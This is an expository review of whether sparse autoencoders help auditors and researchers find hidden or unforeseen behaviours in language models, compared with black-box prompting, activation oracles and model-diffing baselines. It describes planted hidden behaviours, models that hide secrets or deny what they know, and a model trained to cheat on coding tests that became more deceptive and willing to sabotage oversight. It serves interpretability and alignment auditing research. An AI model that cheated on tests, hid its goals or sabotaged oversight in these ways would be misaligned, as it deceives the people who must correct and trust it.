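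The gap also affects how researchers should judge SAEs outside an audit. To choose the SAE filter's threshold, the team gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 the planted behaviour and had it judge whether each set of labels would help a blind auditor. The prompt included a warning against signals that a busy auditor would miss, but a judge who has the answer will still struggle to assess the labels as someone without it would. The same concern applies to latent 30277 in the rebuilt auditing game, which looked significant to researchers who already knew the biases.

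### Would a stronger agent close the gap?

The investigator in AuditBench was Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models. A stronger model would probably make better use of the programming label, though Sheshadri and colleagues think tool design may matter less as agents become more capable. A stronger agent would also ask better questions without any tool, so the difference between SAEs and chat might not grow. No published AuditBench run seems to test this.

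In the 2026 rerun of Anthropic's auditing game, SAEs still didn't reliably help an agent using Claude Sonnet 4.6, which is mildly discouraging. Changing the agent also can't fix every failure. No white-box tool helped with the model that favours Anthropic researchers, most likely because the fixed questions never mentioned Anthropic. With scaffolded user persona sampling, the model wrote messages from users who said they worked there. The agent then found the behaviour in 15 of 16 runs on the document-trained version with SFT and 14 of 16 on the transcript-trained one.

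A stronger agent might therefore get more from SAEs if it could choose the prompts. Letting it choose would be a fairer test than giving it the same fixed list.

### Rival tools that don't need a dictionary

The comparison with activation oracles is more damaging to SAEs than the comparison with black-box tools, because both methods read the same kind of internal activity. Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, trained language models to answer plain questions about another model's activations. The oracle receives a prompt with placeholder tokens, and the researchers add an activation *v* from the other model at each placeholder:

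$$h' = h + \lVert h \rVert \frac{v}{\lVert v \rVert}$$

Here *h* is the oracle's own activation at that point. The scaling gives the added vector the same length as *h*, so activations from different sources have a similar influence. The oracle was trained on about a million examples. In some, it answered questions about the other model's system prompt or a property of the text, and in others it predicted the words before or after the activations.

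An activation oracle needs a question, but the question can be open-ended. In AuditBench, Sheshadri and colleagues asked the same default question five times at every token position. Activation oracles and one form of steering were the strongest white-box tools, and each did better than chat on eight of the 14 behaviours. The oracle's answer is a sentence, so the agent doesn't have to piece together an idea from dozens of SAE feature labels, but the answers were sometimes too general or noisy to be useful.

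Oracles are hard to evaluate because, as *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) points out, an oracle may reconstruct the surrounding text from an activation and answer from that, without reading anything else about the model's internal state. This matters less in AuditBench because every model receives the same 50 questions, so an oracle that recovered only the text would give much the same answers for every model.

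The Jacobian lens is a newer alternative, which Anthropic researchers introduced in July 2026 in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. It measures how a small change to an activation in layer ℓ would change the model's final layer, averages this effect over many prompts, and uses the average to translate the activation into words:

$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial h_{\text{final}}}{\partial h_\ell}\right], \qquad \text{readout}(h_\ell) = \mathrm{softmax}\left(W_U\,\mathrm{norm}(J_\ell h_\ell)\right)$$

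*W*<sub>U</sub> is the matrix that the model uses to turn its last activation into scores for each token. *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (2026) explains that the logit lens is the special case in which *J* leaves the activation unchanged. Using the logit lens therefore means assuming that the model already stores a concept in its output form, which is often false in early layers.

Like an SAE, the Jacobian lens doesn't require anyone to name a concept beforehand. Its entries are the model's own tokens, so it also needs no labels, and a wrong description can't make an auditor miss a useful result. However, it works mainly with single tokens, so an auditor might see "dosage" and "smaller", for instance, and have to work out the connection. Barez and colleagues add that it works best only within a certain range of layers.

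A newer method, from *Introspection Adapters* (2026), trains added weights that make a model report the behaviours it has learned. With these weights, the AuditBench agent succeeded in 59% of runs, compared with 53% for the next-best method and 44% for the best white-box method. These figures seem to predate a correction to AuditBench, so the 59% isn't directly comparable with the 58.0% in the table above.

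### Secrets that a model uses but won't reveal

An easier task for SAEs is to find one specific fact that a model is using. In *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025) trained three kinds of secretive model. The Taboo models give hints about a secret word without saying it. Another model follows an instruction written in Base64, a way of encoding text, but never reveals the instruction. The User Gender models answer as though the user were a woman or a man, while denying that they know the user's gender.

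An earlier experiment had shown why SAEs might work here. In *Towards eliciting latent knowledge from LLMs with mechanistic interpretability* (2025), a Taboo model gave hints about its secret word, "smile", without ever writing it. A latent for "smile" was strongly active on several tokens while the model gave those hints.

Cywiński and colleagues ranked the latents with a better formula than AuditBench's:

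$$\mathrm{score}(f) = \bar{a}_f \cdot \log\frac{1}{d_f}$$

The first factor is the latent's average activity on the selected tokens, and *d* is how often the latent is active in a large body of text. A latent that is active on one token in 10,000 gets the same score as one that is active on one token in ten with only a quarter of the activity. This lowers the rank of latents that are active in almost every conversation, which AuditBench had to filter out by their labels.

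The researchers then gave the results to a small language model, which had to guess the secret from a single exchange. It was told what sort of secret to look for, so this was not a search for unknown unknowns. On ordinary conversations, SAEs and the logit lens both improved its guesses in most settings. The improvement came from something the training had added, since the same information from the unaltered model generally didn't help. The exception was a slight improvement with the Base64 instructions, which the unaltered model could already partly decode.

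Lists of tokens helped the auditor more than SAE labels did. A token can be the secret word itself, whereas a label describes a broader idea and may be inaccurate. An SAE can also be used to list the tokens closest to a latent's direction, so part of this weakness comes from the labels rather than the SAE itself.

When the prompts asked for the secret directly, black-box methods did much better than white-box methods, though white-box methods still improved on the plain transcript. If the researchers started the model's reply with words such as "My secret is", or had the model write the user's next message, the auditor succeeded over 90% of the time with the Base64 and gender models. One reason white-box methods did worse is that a model can refuse a direct question without using the secret, so its activations may contain no trace of it. An auditor who relies on an SAE therefore has to get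 the model to use the secret first.

Karvonen and colleagues later ran activation oracles on the same tests. Their oracle identified the Taboo word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier white-box method, and scored 59% on the Base64 instructions, compared with 52%. The best earlier white-box methods on these two tests used the logit lens. For user gender, the best earlier white-box method used an SAE, and the oracle outperformed it too.

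### Audits of clinical bias

Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026), in *How to Train Your Model Organism*, planted flaws closer to those a real model might pick up from its data. They trained versions of Llama 3.1 8B to diagnose rheumatoid arthritis too readily in women, to recommend aggressive treatment for young patients, or to prefer low doses for Asian patients. They then audited the 163 of 603 versions that showed their bias reliably without applying it much to other patients.

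The auditor was Gemma 4 31B, an open language model. It was told that the medical model it was auditing might be biased, and it started with ten of that model's answers. It could then write its own cases, with up to 15 turns and 40,000 tokens. Looking at a white-box tool used two turns. A judge scored the auditor's final description from 1 to 5 for how well it matched the planted bias.

The researchers used Goodfire's SAE for the 8B model, wrote new labels for its latents from clinical notes, and dropped labels that poorly predicted when a latent is active. The auditor saw the 50 most active latents for the question and another 50 for the answer. It looked at the SAE in 61% of audits, more often than at the Jacobian lens (56%) or honesty steering (25%).

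All three tools improved the audit for the race bias but tended to hinder it for the age bias, where steering lowered the score by 0.21 points. In one case, steering made the model mention lithium, a drug that was not in the original answer. The auditor concluded that the model was fixated on bipolar disorder and never tested whether the patient's age affected its answers.

The race bias was also the easiest to find without white-box tools, and age was the hardest. When the models were asked to reason step by step, their reasoning cited the patient's race in 79% of answers that showed the race bias, compared with 44% for gender and 9% for age. Across the models, this rate correlated strongly with black-box success (0.79). So the SAE helped with race, where the bias was often already visible in the models' reasoning, but it didn't solve the age cases, where auditors most needed an alternative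 to prompting.

This weighs against the idea that SAEs become more useful as a behaviour becomes harder to see in the output. It isn't a failure to find something unforeseen, though, because auditors routinely check for bias by age, race and gender. The Jacobian lens has a similar problem, but its readout helped in one case. For a race-biased model, it listed "Asians" and "ethnicity" beside "dosage", "minimal" and "smaller". The auditor identified underdosing when it had those words, but had reported only vague "clinically unsound" decisions without them.

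The auditor also used an average of only 3.4 of its 15 turns when it had only black-box access, although its instructions encouraged it to use most or all of them. As in AuditBench, some of the failures therefore reflect the investigator's limitations more than those of the tools.

### Do planted behaviours resemble natural ones?

The models in these tests acquired their flaws through brief training on one subject, whereas a natural flaw usually develops over a long training process, among thousands of other changes. Sheshadri and colleagues acknowledge that such narrow training may change a small, readable part of the model's activity and make the behaviour easier to find than a natural one.

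Training a model without unrelated conversations can make white-box tools in particular look better than they are. For an earlier draft of their paper, Cywiński and colleagues trained the Taboo and gender models this way. The Taboo models' activations were always biased towards the secret, which made the white-box methods look unrealistically good. The team fixed this by adding at least ten ordinary examples for every secret one.

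Careless training may also make a planted behaviour harder to find with a white-box tool. Wang and colleagues examined two published sets of altered models and found that training had made many of them worse at ordinary conversation. When they retrained 80 of these models by a gentler method, those whose general abilities recovered most also tended to become easier to audit with the logit lens. The link wasn't statistically reliable for the SAE method they tested, so we don't know whether it applies to SAEs.

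Document training seems to especially favour one black-box tool, scaffolded text completion, which found the behaviour in 86.6% of runs on document-trained models with SFT and 82.6% on those with KTO. Its overall rate was 58.0%, so it must have averaged only about 31% on transcript-trained models. This makes sense because a model trained on 40,000 documents about PRISM-4's flaw is likely to write more of them when given the start of one. A natural flaw would rarely be described in so many training documents.

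The choice of behaviours also favours tools that start from a list of familiar worries. The prompt AuditBench's helper model uses for writing scenarios includes the hint that the flaw relates to "general worries we might have about AI safety and alignment". This hint helps when the flaw is flattery or a secret loyalty, but it would be useless, or even misleading, for a problem that nobody has worried about, where SAEs are supposed to be most valuable.

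The altered models may also show their behaviours less consistently than the benchmark's summary suggests. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) screened 13 of AuditBench's smaller models, which use Qwen3 14B, and only seven passed. To pass, a model had to show its behaviour on more than half of the relevant prompts and clearly more often than the original Qwen. AuditBench's main results come from the larger Llama models, but weakly planted behaviours would lower every tool's score and make real differences between tools harder to see.

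On balance, these problems probably make black-box tools look better against SAEs than they would in a search for something unforeseen. But they can't easily explain why SAEs did worse than activation oracles. Both tools read the altered model's activations, and researchers trained both on the original model, before anyone planted a behaviour, so anything unnatural about the planted behaviours should affect both similarly.

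AuditBench also contained one problem that nobody had planted. While checking the quality of the first set of models, Sheshadri and colleagues used a language model to search 11,060 audit transcripts for odd behaviour other than the planted kind. The search found that some models continued past the end of their reply and made up the user's next message. This happened in 20.3% of the transcripts, almost all from KTO models. The team traced it to the training data, where about 11% of the examples had a user's message in place of the assistant's reply. They corrected the data, retrained the models and repeated the experiments, so the current results differ from those in the March post.

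A language model found this unexpected fault by reading text, without access to activations. The team didn't try to find it with SAEs, so we can't say that SAEs would have missed it.

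## Do SAEs find more in text than semantic search or a language model does?

Researchers can also use an SAE to look for unexpected faults in text, like the one in AuditBench's training data. Jiang and colleagues present this as a way to discover unknown unknowns in training data and model outputs. But the alternatives are also strong for this task, because a language model can read the same text and describe unexpected features in it, and an embedding model can search it.

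### From a document to a list of labels

Jiang and colleagues use Llama 3.3 70B as their reader model, with Goodfire's SAE, regardless of which model wrote the text. For each latent, they keep only its highest value on any token in the document (max-pooling). The resulting list of numbers, one per latent, is called an SAE embedding. Each latent can then serve as a yes-or-no label for the document.

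Suppose a 600-token answer about tax law ends with a joke, and a latent for humour is active on only five tokens. Max-pooling keeps each latent's highest value, so the document gets labels for both tax and humour. Averaging over all tokens would reduce the humour latent's value to almost nothing. However, these labels don't show how often a property occurs or how long the document is.

Semantic search uses dense embeddings, which take less computing power, but their individual numbers have no readable meaning. Comparing two documents' embeddings can therefore show that they are similar, but not what they have in common.

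*Sparse Autoencoders are Topic Models* argues that the latents of SAEs trained on embeddings are better understood as themes in the data than as directions for steering a model. That would make them suitable for labelling text, though an SAE can't label a property it has no latent for.

### Comparing models by their answers

Jiang and colleagues first checked whether the method could recover known differences. They used a language model to rewrite 500 chatbot answers in 13 tones, such as casual or sarcastic, and compared each rewritten set with the originals. They also compared film descriptions from one genre with descriptions from other genres. They used GPT-5 to score how well the five latents with the largest frequency differences matched the true difference, with 1 for the same meaning, 0.5 for a related meaning and 0 otherwise. The average score was 0.80 for tones and 0.75 for genres.

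As an alternative, the team also gave GPT-5 both sets of texts and asked it to state the main difference in one sentence. Its answers scored 0.78 for tones and 0.90 for genres. So when a difference is large and appears throughout the dataset, a single prompt works about as well as an SAE, or better.

Real models differ in less obvious ways. The team compared Grok-4, GPT-OSS-120B and Gemini 2.5 Pro each with nine other leading models, using 1,000 chat prompts. It also compared LLaVA-Next with Vicuna-7B, the model it was built from, and tested whether Gemini 2.5 Flash writes code differently when told it is being evaluated or deployed. As a baseline, Gemini 2.5 Flash described how the models' answers to each prompt differed, and the team summarised or clustered those descriptions. Each method could propose up to ten differences per comparison, and a language model checked each one against the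 answers.

On average, the SAE's proposals described larger differences in frequency than the baselines'. The SAE method also used fewer tokens; the table gives the counts in millions.

| Comparison | SAE | Language model, summarised | Language model, clustered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three models, each against nine others | 3.5 | 25.3 | 27.5 |
| LLaVA-Next against Vicuna-7B | 0.7 | 1.7 | 1.3 |
| Evaluation or deployment prompt against neither | 7.4 | 15.4 | 13.3 |

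Jiang and colleagues describe the SAE method as two to eight times cheaper than the baseline. The largest savings come from reusing the latents. The reader model processes each answer once for all comparisons, while the baseline has to reread the answers for each one. For a single pair of models, the SAE method saves only about half the tokens, and that count leaves out training the SAE, which Goodfire had already done.

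The paper's best-known finding is that Grok-4 clarifies ambiguities more often than the other models. One prompt described eggs in a carton and then asked how many had left the "basket". Grok-4 responded that the riddle never mentions a basket and gave answers for several readings. Requests for more context or detail were about 46 percentage points more common in Grok-4's answers than in those of GPT-5, the next-highest model.

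However, a language model also found much the same habit without anyone naming it, in both baselines. The clustered version found that Grok-4 ends with an open invitation for further interaction or clarification, also 46 points more often than GPT-5. The summarised version found that Grok-4 anticipates ambiguities or offers to refine its answer about 18 points more often than its nearest rival.

Other findings differed more between the methods. The SAE showed that LLaVA-Next makes odd appeals to what "everybody" or "nobody" thinks, as when it refused a sexual request and added "nobody likes a dirty talker". The summarised baseline missed this but reported that LLaVA-Next makes more factual errors, reasons less well and is slightly more willing to attempt problematic requests. Most auditors would probably care more about the baseline's findings, but the odd appeals are closer to an unknown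 unknown because it is hard to imagine anyone testing for them.

### A stronger language-model baseline

Two months after Jiang and colleagues released their paper, Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues (2026) tested whether a better-designed language-model method would do as well as SAEs. *Simple LLM Baselines Are Competitive for Model Diffing* compares the two approaches on three pairs of models, using 1,000 prompts from real chatbot conversations. The two papers share an author, Neel Nanda.

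In the improved method, Gemini 2.5 Flash again lists the differences between two answers to each prompt. The method then replaces the models' names with a placeholder, so that "A is wordier" and "B is wordier" go in the same group. It groups the descriptions by meaning and summarises each group as one hypothesis. If at least 65% of the descriptions in a group attribute the trait to the same model, the method names that model in the hypothesis. Otherwise it drops the group.

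Kempf and colleagues also changed the SAE method by giving the reader model the prompt along with the answer, because "Yes, you should do it" means something different after a question about helping a friend than after one about hurting a friend. They also raised the method's number of hypotheses from 10 to 40 to match the language-model method.

On 500 new prompts, the two methods' hypotheses were broadly similar in how often they applied, how reliably they identified the right model, and how interesting three language models rated them. The SAE method was somewhat more accurate in one comparison, between two releases of Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite (72.3% against 63.4%). The methods differed most clearly in how abstract their hypotheses were. When the newer Gemini release used more tables, the language-model method's hypothesis was that it "uses tables to present organized and structured information",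 while the SAE method's was that it used more pipe and hyphen characters. Both were correct, but a reader has to work out that the pipes and hyphens came from tables.

Each method also found things that the other missed. When comparing Qwen 2.5 7B before and after training on risky financial advice, both methods detected the harmful advice. Only the SAE method reported that the retrained model promotes aggressive, rapid-growth strategies, and only the language-model method reported that it makes up facts. The SAE method also missed that the average answer had shrunk from 495.8 tokens to 68.1. In the Gemini comparison, the SAE method explicitly reported more mathematical notation, which the language-model method only implied.

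Missing a sevenfold drop in length looks like a serious failure, and max-pooling may explain part of it. An SAE embedding doesn't record length, so the method can detect a change in length only if some latent tracks it. Under max-pooling, a latent counts as present if it is active anywhere in an answer, so the drop in length could have made hundreds of unrelated latents look less common in the altered model. The method did detect shorter answers from another altered model, though. Length can be measured with one line of code, so an investigator should check it before using either method.

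Both methods missed the planted behaviour in that other model, a version of Gemma 2 9B trained to assume that the user is a woman. They instead reported side effects of the training, such as repetitive answers. Kempf and colleagues then looked for the assumption directly. Only 57 of the 1,000 prompts seemed likely to bring it out. Even on those, fewer than 7% of answers assumed a female user, and the rate did not differ significantly between the original and altered models. A larger set of 513 suitable prompts gave the same result.

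The assumption does appear in the model's answers to relevant questions, such as what to wear to a wedding. The failure therefore came mainly from the choice of prompts. Neither method can find a behaviour that doesn't appear in the text. An SAE applied to the model's own activations might have done better. In the earlier tests of secretive models, that approach helped an auditor guess which gender a model had assumed, though the auditor knew what kind of secret to look for.

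### Why the two papers reach different verdicts

Part of the disagreement comes from how the papers score a hypothesis. Jiang and colleagues measure how much more often a property appears in one model's answers than in the other's. Kempf and colleagues split this into frequency *f*, how often the hypothesis applies at all, and accuracy *a*, how often it points to the right model when it applies. In their set-up, the older kind of score is roughly

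$$\text{difference} = f\,(2a - 1)$$

A hypothesis that applies to 10% of answers and is always right scores 0.1 × 1 = 0.1, the same as one that applies to every answer and is right 55% of the time (1 × 0.1 = 0.1), although the second is barely better than a coin toss.

A worse fault for an auditor is that the combined score favours common differences over rare ones. The language-model method's hypothesis about short answers had a frequency of 82.6% and an accuracy of 94.2%, so it would score about 0.73. Its hypothesis that the altered Qwen gives unethical or dangerous advice was right every time but applied to only 3.4% of answers. It would score 0.034, which places the most alarming finding far below a change in length. The SAE method's broader version of that finding, which included any advice that goes against common practice, applied to 17.2% of answers with 96.5% accuracy and would score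 0.16. An average of such scores could therefore favour the SAE even when both methods had found the same problem.

The papers also made different comparisons. Jiang and colleagues found the clearest advantage for SAEs when comparing one model with nine others. With only two sets of answers, the SAE's proposals proved accurate about as often as the baselines', and the SAE's proposals together covered a similar or slightly smaller share of the answers. Kempf and colleagues tested only pairs, so their result mostly agrees with the earlier paper's results for pairs. Nobody seems to have tried the improved language-model method on the many-model comparison, where SAEs looked best.

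Neither measure counts what a method overlooks. Kempf and colleagues acknowledge that their framework can't detect real differences that a method fails to report, and these differences matter most for unknown unknowns.

### Finding pairs of properties that occur together

A stronger case for SAEs comes from unexpected combinations. A dataset might contain nothing odd in any single property but have, for instance, emojis in nearly all of its Croatian texts. A model trained on it could learn that link. Jiang and colleagues look for such combinations by checking which pairs of latents are active in the same documents more often than chance would predict. Their measure is normalised pointwise mutual information (NPMI):

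$$\mathrm{NPMI}(i,j) = \frac{\log \dfrac{P(i,j)}{P(i)\,P(j)}}{-\log P(i,j)}$$

*P(i)* and *P(j)* are the shares of documents in which each latent is active, and *P(i,j)* is the share in which both are. The result is 1 if the two always occur together, 0 if they occur together as often as expected by chance, and −1 if they never do.

In an invented example, a latent for Croatian is active in 20 of 1,000 documents, a latent for emojis in 25, and both in 10. By chance, we would expect both to be active in 0.5 documents (1,000 × 0.02 × 0.025). The observed number is 20 times that, so NPMI is log 20 divided by −log 0.01, or 3.00 / 4.61 = 0.65. The measure needs a minimum count, because two latents that are each active in only one document would score the maximum of 1 if it were the same document.

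Most high-scoring pairs are dull, such as "dog" and "pet". The team therefore kept only pairs whose labels have very different meanings and whose NPMI was above 0.6 in some analyses and above 0.8 in others. The invented pair would pass only the 0.6 cut-off.

To test the method, the researchers planted correlations by hiding ten texts among 990 from the Pile, a large public collection of training text. The hidden texts were Croatian texts full of emojis in one test, explanations of baseball rules in slang in another, and conservative economic opinions in academic prose in a third. The SAE method recovered pairs that matched the planted correlations. The baseline, a language model that read all 1,000 texts and could propose up to ten correlations, gave different answers when the researchers shuffled the texts.

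The team then repeated the baseline test on ten batches of 1,000 texts, with different shares of planted text. The table shows the number of batches, out of ten, in which the language model found each link.

| Planted link | 1% of texts | 0.5% of texts | 0.2% of texts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseball and slang | 10 | 4 | 0 |
| Economics and conservatism | 6 | 3 | 1 |
| Economics and academic tone | 2 | 1 | 0 |
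| Croatian and emojis | 1 | 2 | 0 |

This is probably the best controlled evidence that SAEs can find something in text that a language model misses. The language model can miss a link because it has to pick it out from two or ten of the 1,000 documents it reads at once, while the SAE method counts every pair and so can't skip one.

But the test was easier for the SAE in one respect. The language model had to name the link in one of its ten proposals, whereas the SAE method succeeded if a matching pair appeared anywhere among its candidates. The researchers found the matches by searching the labels for words such as "Croatian" and "slang". An investigator who didn't know what had been planted would have to spot the pair while reading the list. The dictionary allows about two billion pairs, so even strict filters can leave many to read. The language model was Gemini 2.5 Flash, which the team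 chose for its low cost, and a stronger model might well have done better.

The dictionary's size also matters. When the researchers tried SAEs for the much smaller Gemma 2 2B, one with about 65,000 latents recovered some of the planted links, with much more noise, and one with about 16,000 recovered none. The smaller SAE had no latent labelled "Croatian" or even "Slavic", so that link could not have appeared in any list.

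On real data, the method found that offensive language in a set of internet comments tends to occur with mentions of race, gender and religion. In the Pile, it linked software to a question-and-answer format, which reflects the dataset's many Stack Exchange pages. The language model also proposed this second link, several times in different words.

Tulu-3 has a habit of writing "I hope it is correct", a phrase that a related model, Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, never used. The researchers found the habit through a link between maths in the prompt and "hope" in the response. The language model did not propose this link. Its 100 proposals for the same 10,000 training examples mostly described obvious patterns, such as a request for a translation followed by a translation.

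This nearly meets all four conditions for a convincing discovery. Nobody had listed the habit, a ranking of latents pointed to it, a separate test confirmed it, and another method missed it. But Tulu-3's developers already knew the phrase, since they had told the model that generated the data to use it. The new finding seems to be that Tulu-3 had learned to use it outside maths. The comparison also left out a simple method, counting repeated phrases. That would probably have found "I hope it is correct" quickly, though it wouldn't have shown that the phrase depends on whether a question has several parts and a named character.

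The team used the same approach to see how OpenAI's models changed from GPT-3.5 Turbo to GPT-5. The link between one pair of latents grew stronger, which suggested that newer models increasingly describe objects as if they were alive when asked to role-play. A language-model judge confirmed the trend on 185 new role-play prompts, and GPT-5 described objects this way almost every time. The researchers picked this pair from about 70 candidates largely out of interest and don't report a baseline for it, so we don't know whether a language model would have found the trend too.

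### Hypotheses about what predicts an outcome

Sometimes an investigator knows an outcome, such as which headlines got more clicks, but not its cause. *Sparse Autoencoders for Hypothesis Generation* (Movva, Peng and colleagues, 2025) introduces a method for this called HypotheSAEs. It embeds each text as a whole and trains a small SAE on those embeddings, so the dictionary fits the data under study. Lasso, a regression with a penalty that favours few predictors, then selects the latents that best predict the outcome. A language model describes each selected latent, and people can test the description as a hypothesis without the SAE.

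The last step can fail if the description doesn't match the latent. Movva and colleagues prove a limit on how much this can cost. Let *S* be the gap in the average outcome between texts that have a property and texts that lack it, with outcomes scaled from 0 to 1. Then

$$S(\text{description}) \ge S(\text{latent}) - \delta$$

where δ measures how badly the description fits the latent. When both are rare, δ is roughly the share of errors, taking whichever is worse of precision and recall. Suppose headlines that activate a latent succeed 60% of the time and others 45%, a gap of 0.15. If the description is 95% right on both measures, δ is about 0.05, so the described property must have a gap of at least about 0.10. If it is only 80% right, δ is about 0.20 and the formula guarantees nothing. The hypothesis may still be true, but the latent's success is no longer proof of it.

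HypotheSAEs produced 60 hypotheses about headlines, speeches in the US Congress and restaurant reviews, and 45 were statistically significant. Each of three baselines, including methods that use a language model to propose hypotheses, had at most 24. On artificial datasets with known answers, HypotheSAEs scored at least 0.06 higher than the baselines on F1, a measure from 0 to 1 that combines precision and recall. It was more than ten times faster and cheaper than recent language-model methods, and about as fast and cheap as BERTopic, a standard tool that sorts texts into topics.

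Some of the hypotheses were unsurprising, such as that Republicans talk more about illegal immigration. Others were new, even though researchers had already studied the headline and speech datasets in detail. These are good results for discovery, but the method needs a measured outcome for each text, so an auditor who doesn't know which responses are bad has no outcome to predict.

Later work uses more careful statistics. *Conditional Hypothesis Generation for LLM-Based Text Analysis with Researcher-Specified Covariates* (2026) lets researchers account for other variables when selecting latents. *Interpretable Discovery from Unstructured Data* (2025), which applies SAEs to questions in economics, generates and tests hypotheses on a large scale. The testing matters because, for almost any outcome, some of the thousands of latents in a dictionary will predict it by chance.

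SAEs can also show which kinds of text one model predicts better than another. *BehaviorBox* (Tjuatja and Neubig, 2025) represented each word by an embedding of its context and the probabilities that two models gave it, then trained an SAE on these representations. The chat version of Llama 2 7B predicted text worse overall than the version without chat training, but it did better on 17 of the 26 features that separated the two, many of them related to narrative style.

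Tjuatja and Neubig also tested whether such features carry over to text that the models write. They chose eight strings, such as tabs and commas, that one of two larger models had predicted better than the other. Six were significantly more common in that model's own writing. A language model that reads only finished answers has no access to these prediction probabilities. But the researchers judged the features mostly by inspection and didn't test a rival discovery method, so BehaviorBox doesn't show that an SAE was necessary.

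### Searching and grouping by property

Semantic search is better at finding texts about a subject than texts that have a property without mentioning it. When Jiang and colleagues searched for responses in which a model is stuck in a repetitive loop, a search using a dense embedding returned a text about a model's context memory becoming corrupted. The SAE returned a French text that repeated "de la peur et de la peur" ("of fear and of fear").

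A broader test used 30 to 50 queries for each of six collections of 10,000 texts. The SAE method finds latents whose labels match the query and ranks the texts by how strongly those latents activate. The strongest competing method had a language model write phrases that might appear in a matching text, then searched for each phrase with a dense embedding. The scores are mean average precision, where 1 means every relevant text ranks above every irrelevant one.

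| Texts | Dense embedding with phrases | SAE | Both combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| User prompts | 0.412 | 0.361 | 0.470 |
| Model responses | 0.373 | 0.418 | 0.476 |
| Reasoning traces | 0.333 | 0.409 | 0.396 |
| The Pile | 0.446 | 0.443 | 0.530 |
| Biology abstracts | 0.524 | 0.529 | 0.585 |
| Short stories | 0.406 | 0.468 | 0.496 |

Results varied widely between queries, which the averages don't show. With the best settings for each method, the SAE raised the score for repetitive loops from 0.129 to 0.532 and for prompts with emojis from 0.066 to 0.480. But it lowered the score for requests for jokes from 0.860 to 0.443 and for programming questions in the Pile from 0.759 to 0.197. The score for sexually explicit text fell from 0.436 to 0.063, perhaps partly because Goodfire had filtered explicit material out of the dictionary. The two methods fail on different queries, so combining them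 gave the best result on every collection except the reasoning traces.

Clustering shows a similar contrast. Dense embeddings sorted 1,000 worked solutions to school maths problems by content, such as money or travel times. An SAE embedding restricted to latents about step-by-step reasoning sorted them by how the author explained the answer, for example with "first" and "then" or with "so" and "since". This was a targeted use, though, because the user had to ask for reasoning style. Without such a restriction, the SAE embedding still grouped film descriptions by how they were written, such as by putting together those that open with "The story of". Neither kind of embedding managed to sort tweets by emotion.

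### When can someone guess the query?

The search results show that SAEs make a good index, but they aren't direct evidence about discovery, because the researchers wrote every query. This is a minor limitation for familiar worries, since an auditor can search for flattery, hedging or threats without an SAE, and a language model can write hundreds more queries in a few minutes. Even a hidden cause may be easy to guess if the field already has a name for it, as with "reward model" in the rerun of Anthropic's auditing game.

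Guessing what to search for is much harder when each property is ordinary and only the combination is strange. Someone might search Tulu-3's training data for maths problems or for expressions of hope, but would have no obvious reason to search for both together. Writing more queries doesn't help much, because the number of pairs grows with the square of the number of properties. With 1,000 properties, there are about 500,000 pairs.

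A language model that reads the texts without a query spares the investigator from guessing what to search for, but it is hard to scale. Checking 10,000 documents for each of the dictionary's 61,521 labelled properties would take about 615 million judgements. An SAE gives a rough answer to all of them after the reader model has processed each document once. Cheaper language models will narrow this gap, and a model can judge many properties in one call, but it still needs the list of properties, which the dictionary provides. For comparing two models' answers, a language model is probably the better place to start. An SAE is more likely to be worth the effort when the dataset is large and the problem could be a rare link between two ordinary things.

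## Have SAEs revealed anything unforeseen where nothing was planted?

SAEs have led researchers to harmless surprises in text, such as Tulu-3's misplaced "I hope it is correct". Researchers have also reported surprises from inside models in which nobody had planted anything for auditors to find. These cases are closer to a real audit, but without a known answer to check against, a finding can look more impressive than it was. Its significance depends largely on what the researchers already expected and whether a simpler method would have found the same thing.

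### Personas behind emergent misalignment

*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* is about emergent misalignment, the broad misbehaviour that can follow training on narrowly bad data. In one example, OpenAI's researchers trained GPT-4o on wrong advice about car maintenance. When a user then needed money quickly, the model suggested robbing a bank and starting a Ponzi scheme. The researchers had planted the bad car advice but had not trained the model to recommend crime.

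Other researchers had already reported emergent misalignment, but OpenAI's SAE helped explain why training on bad car advice would affect a model's behaviour in unrelated areas. Of the ten latents that most strongly control the misbehaviour, one is the toxic-persona latent and six others relate to sarcasm or something close to it, such as descriptions of what not to do. OpenAI's explanation is that GPT-4o learned many kinds of character from its pre-training text, and that training on bad advice makes it act more like the unpleasant ones. Earlier work had already linked a model's false answers to the persona it adopts, but probably no one considered sarcasm a likely factor.

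The researchers ranked the latents by their average rise in activity across nine misaligned models, using 44 prompts known to bring out the misbehaviour. They then steered with each of the top 40 latents, adjusting the strength so that at most 10% of answers became incoherent. Adding the toxic-persona direction made the original GPT-4o misbehave, and subtracting it from the fine-tuned models suppressed the misbehaviour.

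The table compares this ranking with the one that the researchers made without those prompts, from 100 random examples of each fine-tuning dataset.

| Latent | Rank on prompts that bring out the misbehaviour | Rank on the training data |
|---|---|---|
| Toxic persona | 10 | 58 |
| Sarcasm and satire | 31 | 45 |
| Sarcasm in fiction | 55 | 47 |
| Sarcastic advice | 89 | 73 |
| Understatement | 249 | 322 |
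| Scathing reviews | 269 | 316 |
| Conflict in fiction | 274 | Below 1,000 |
| "What not to do" | 340 | 795 |
| Miscellaneous fiction | 401 | 573 |
| First-person narrative | 573 | Below 1,000 |

Someone could read the top 100 labels in a few minutes, but would still have to guess that the labels for the toxic persona and the three kinds of sarcasm mattered more than the other 96.

The toxic-persona latent might also be useful as an early warning. When the researchers mixed good and bad training data, its activity rose substantially at 5% bad examples, while the model's answers showed misalignment only at 25% for health advice and 75% for code. The latent was also more active in a version of GPT-4o trained to cheat on coding tests, although that model scored 0% on the main misalignment test. Further tests showed that the model had become more deceptive and more willing to sabotage oversight,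 so a latent found through one problem was a sign of others that the standard test had missed. But by then the researchers were using the latent to detect a known concept, and they chose the further tests because they already suspected that cheating might spread to other behavior.

Someone reading the models' reasoning could also have reached the persona explanation. OpenAI trained versions of its reasoning model o3-mini to give bad answers, and some of them wrote in their chain of thought that they were playing a "bad boy" or another character. GPT-4o doesn't write out its reasoning this way, so the SAE was more useful there.

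### Similar directions without an SAE

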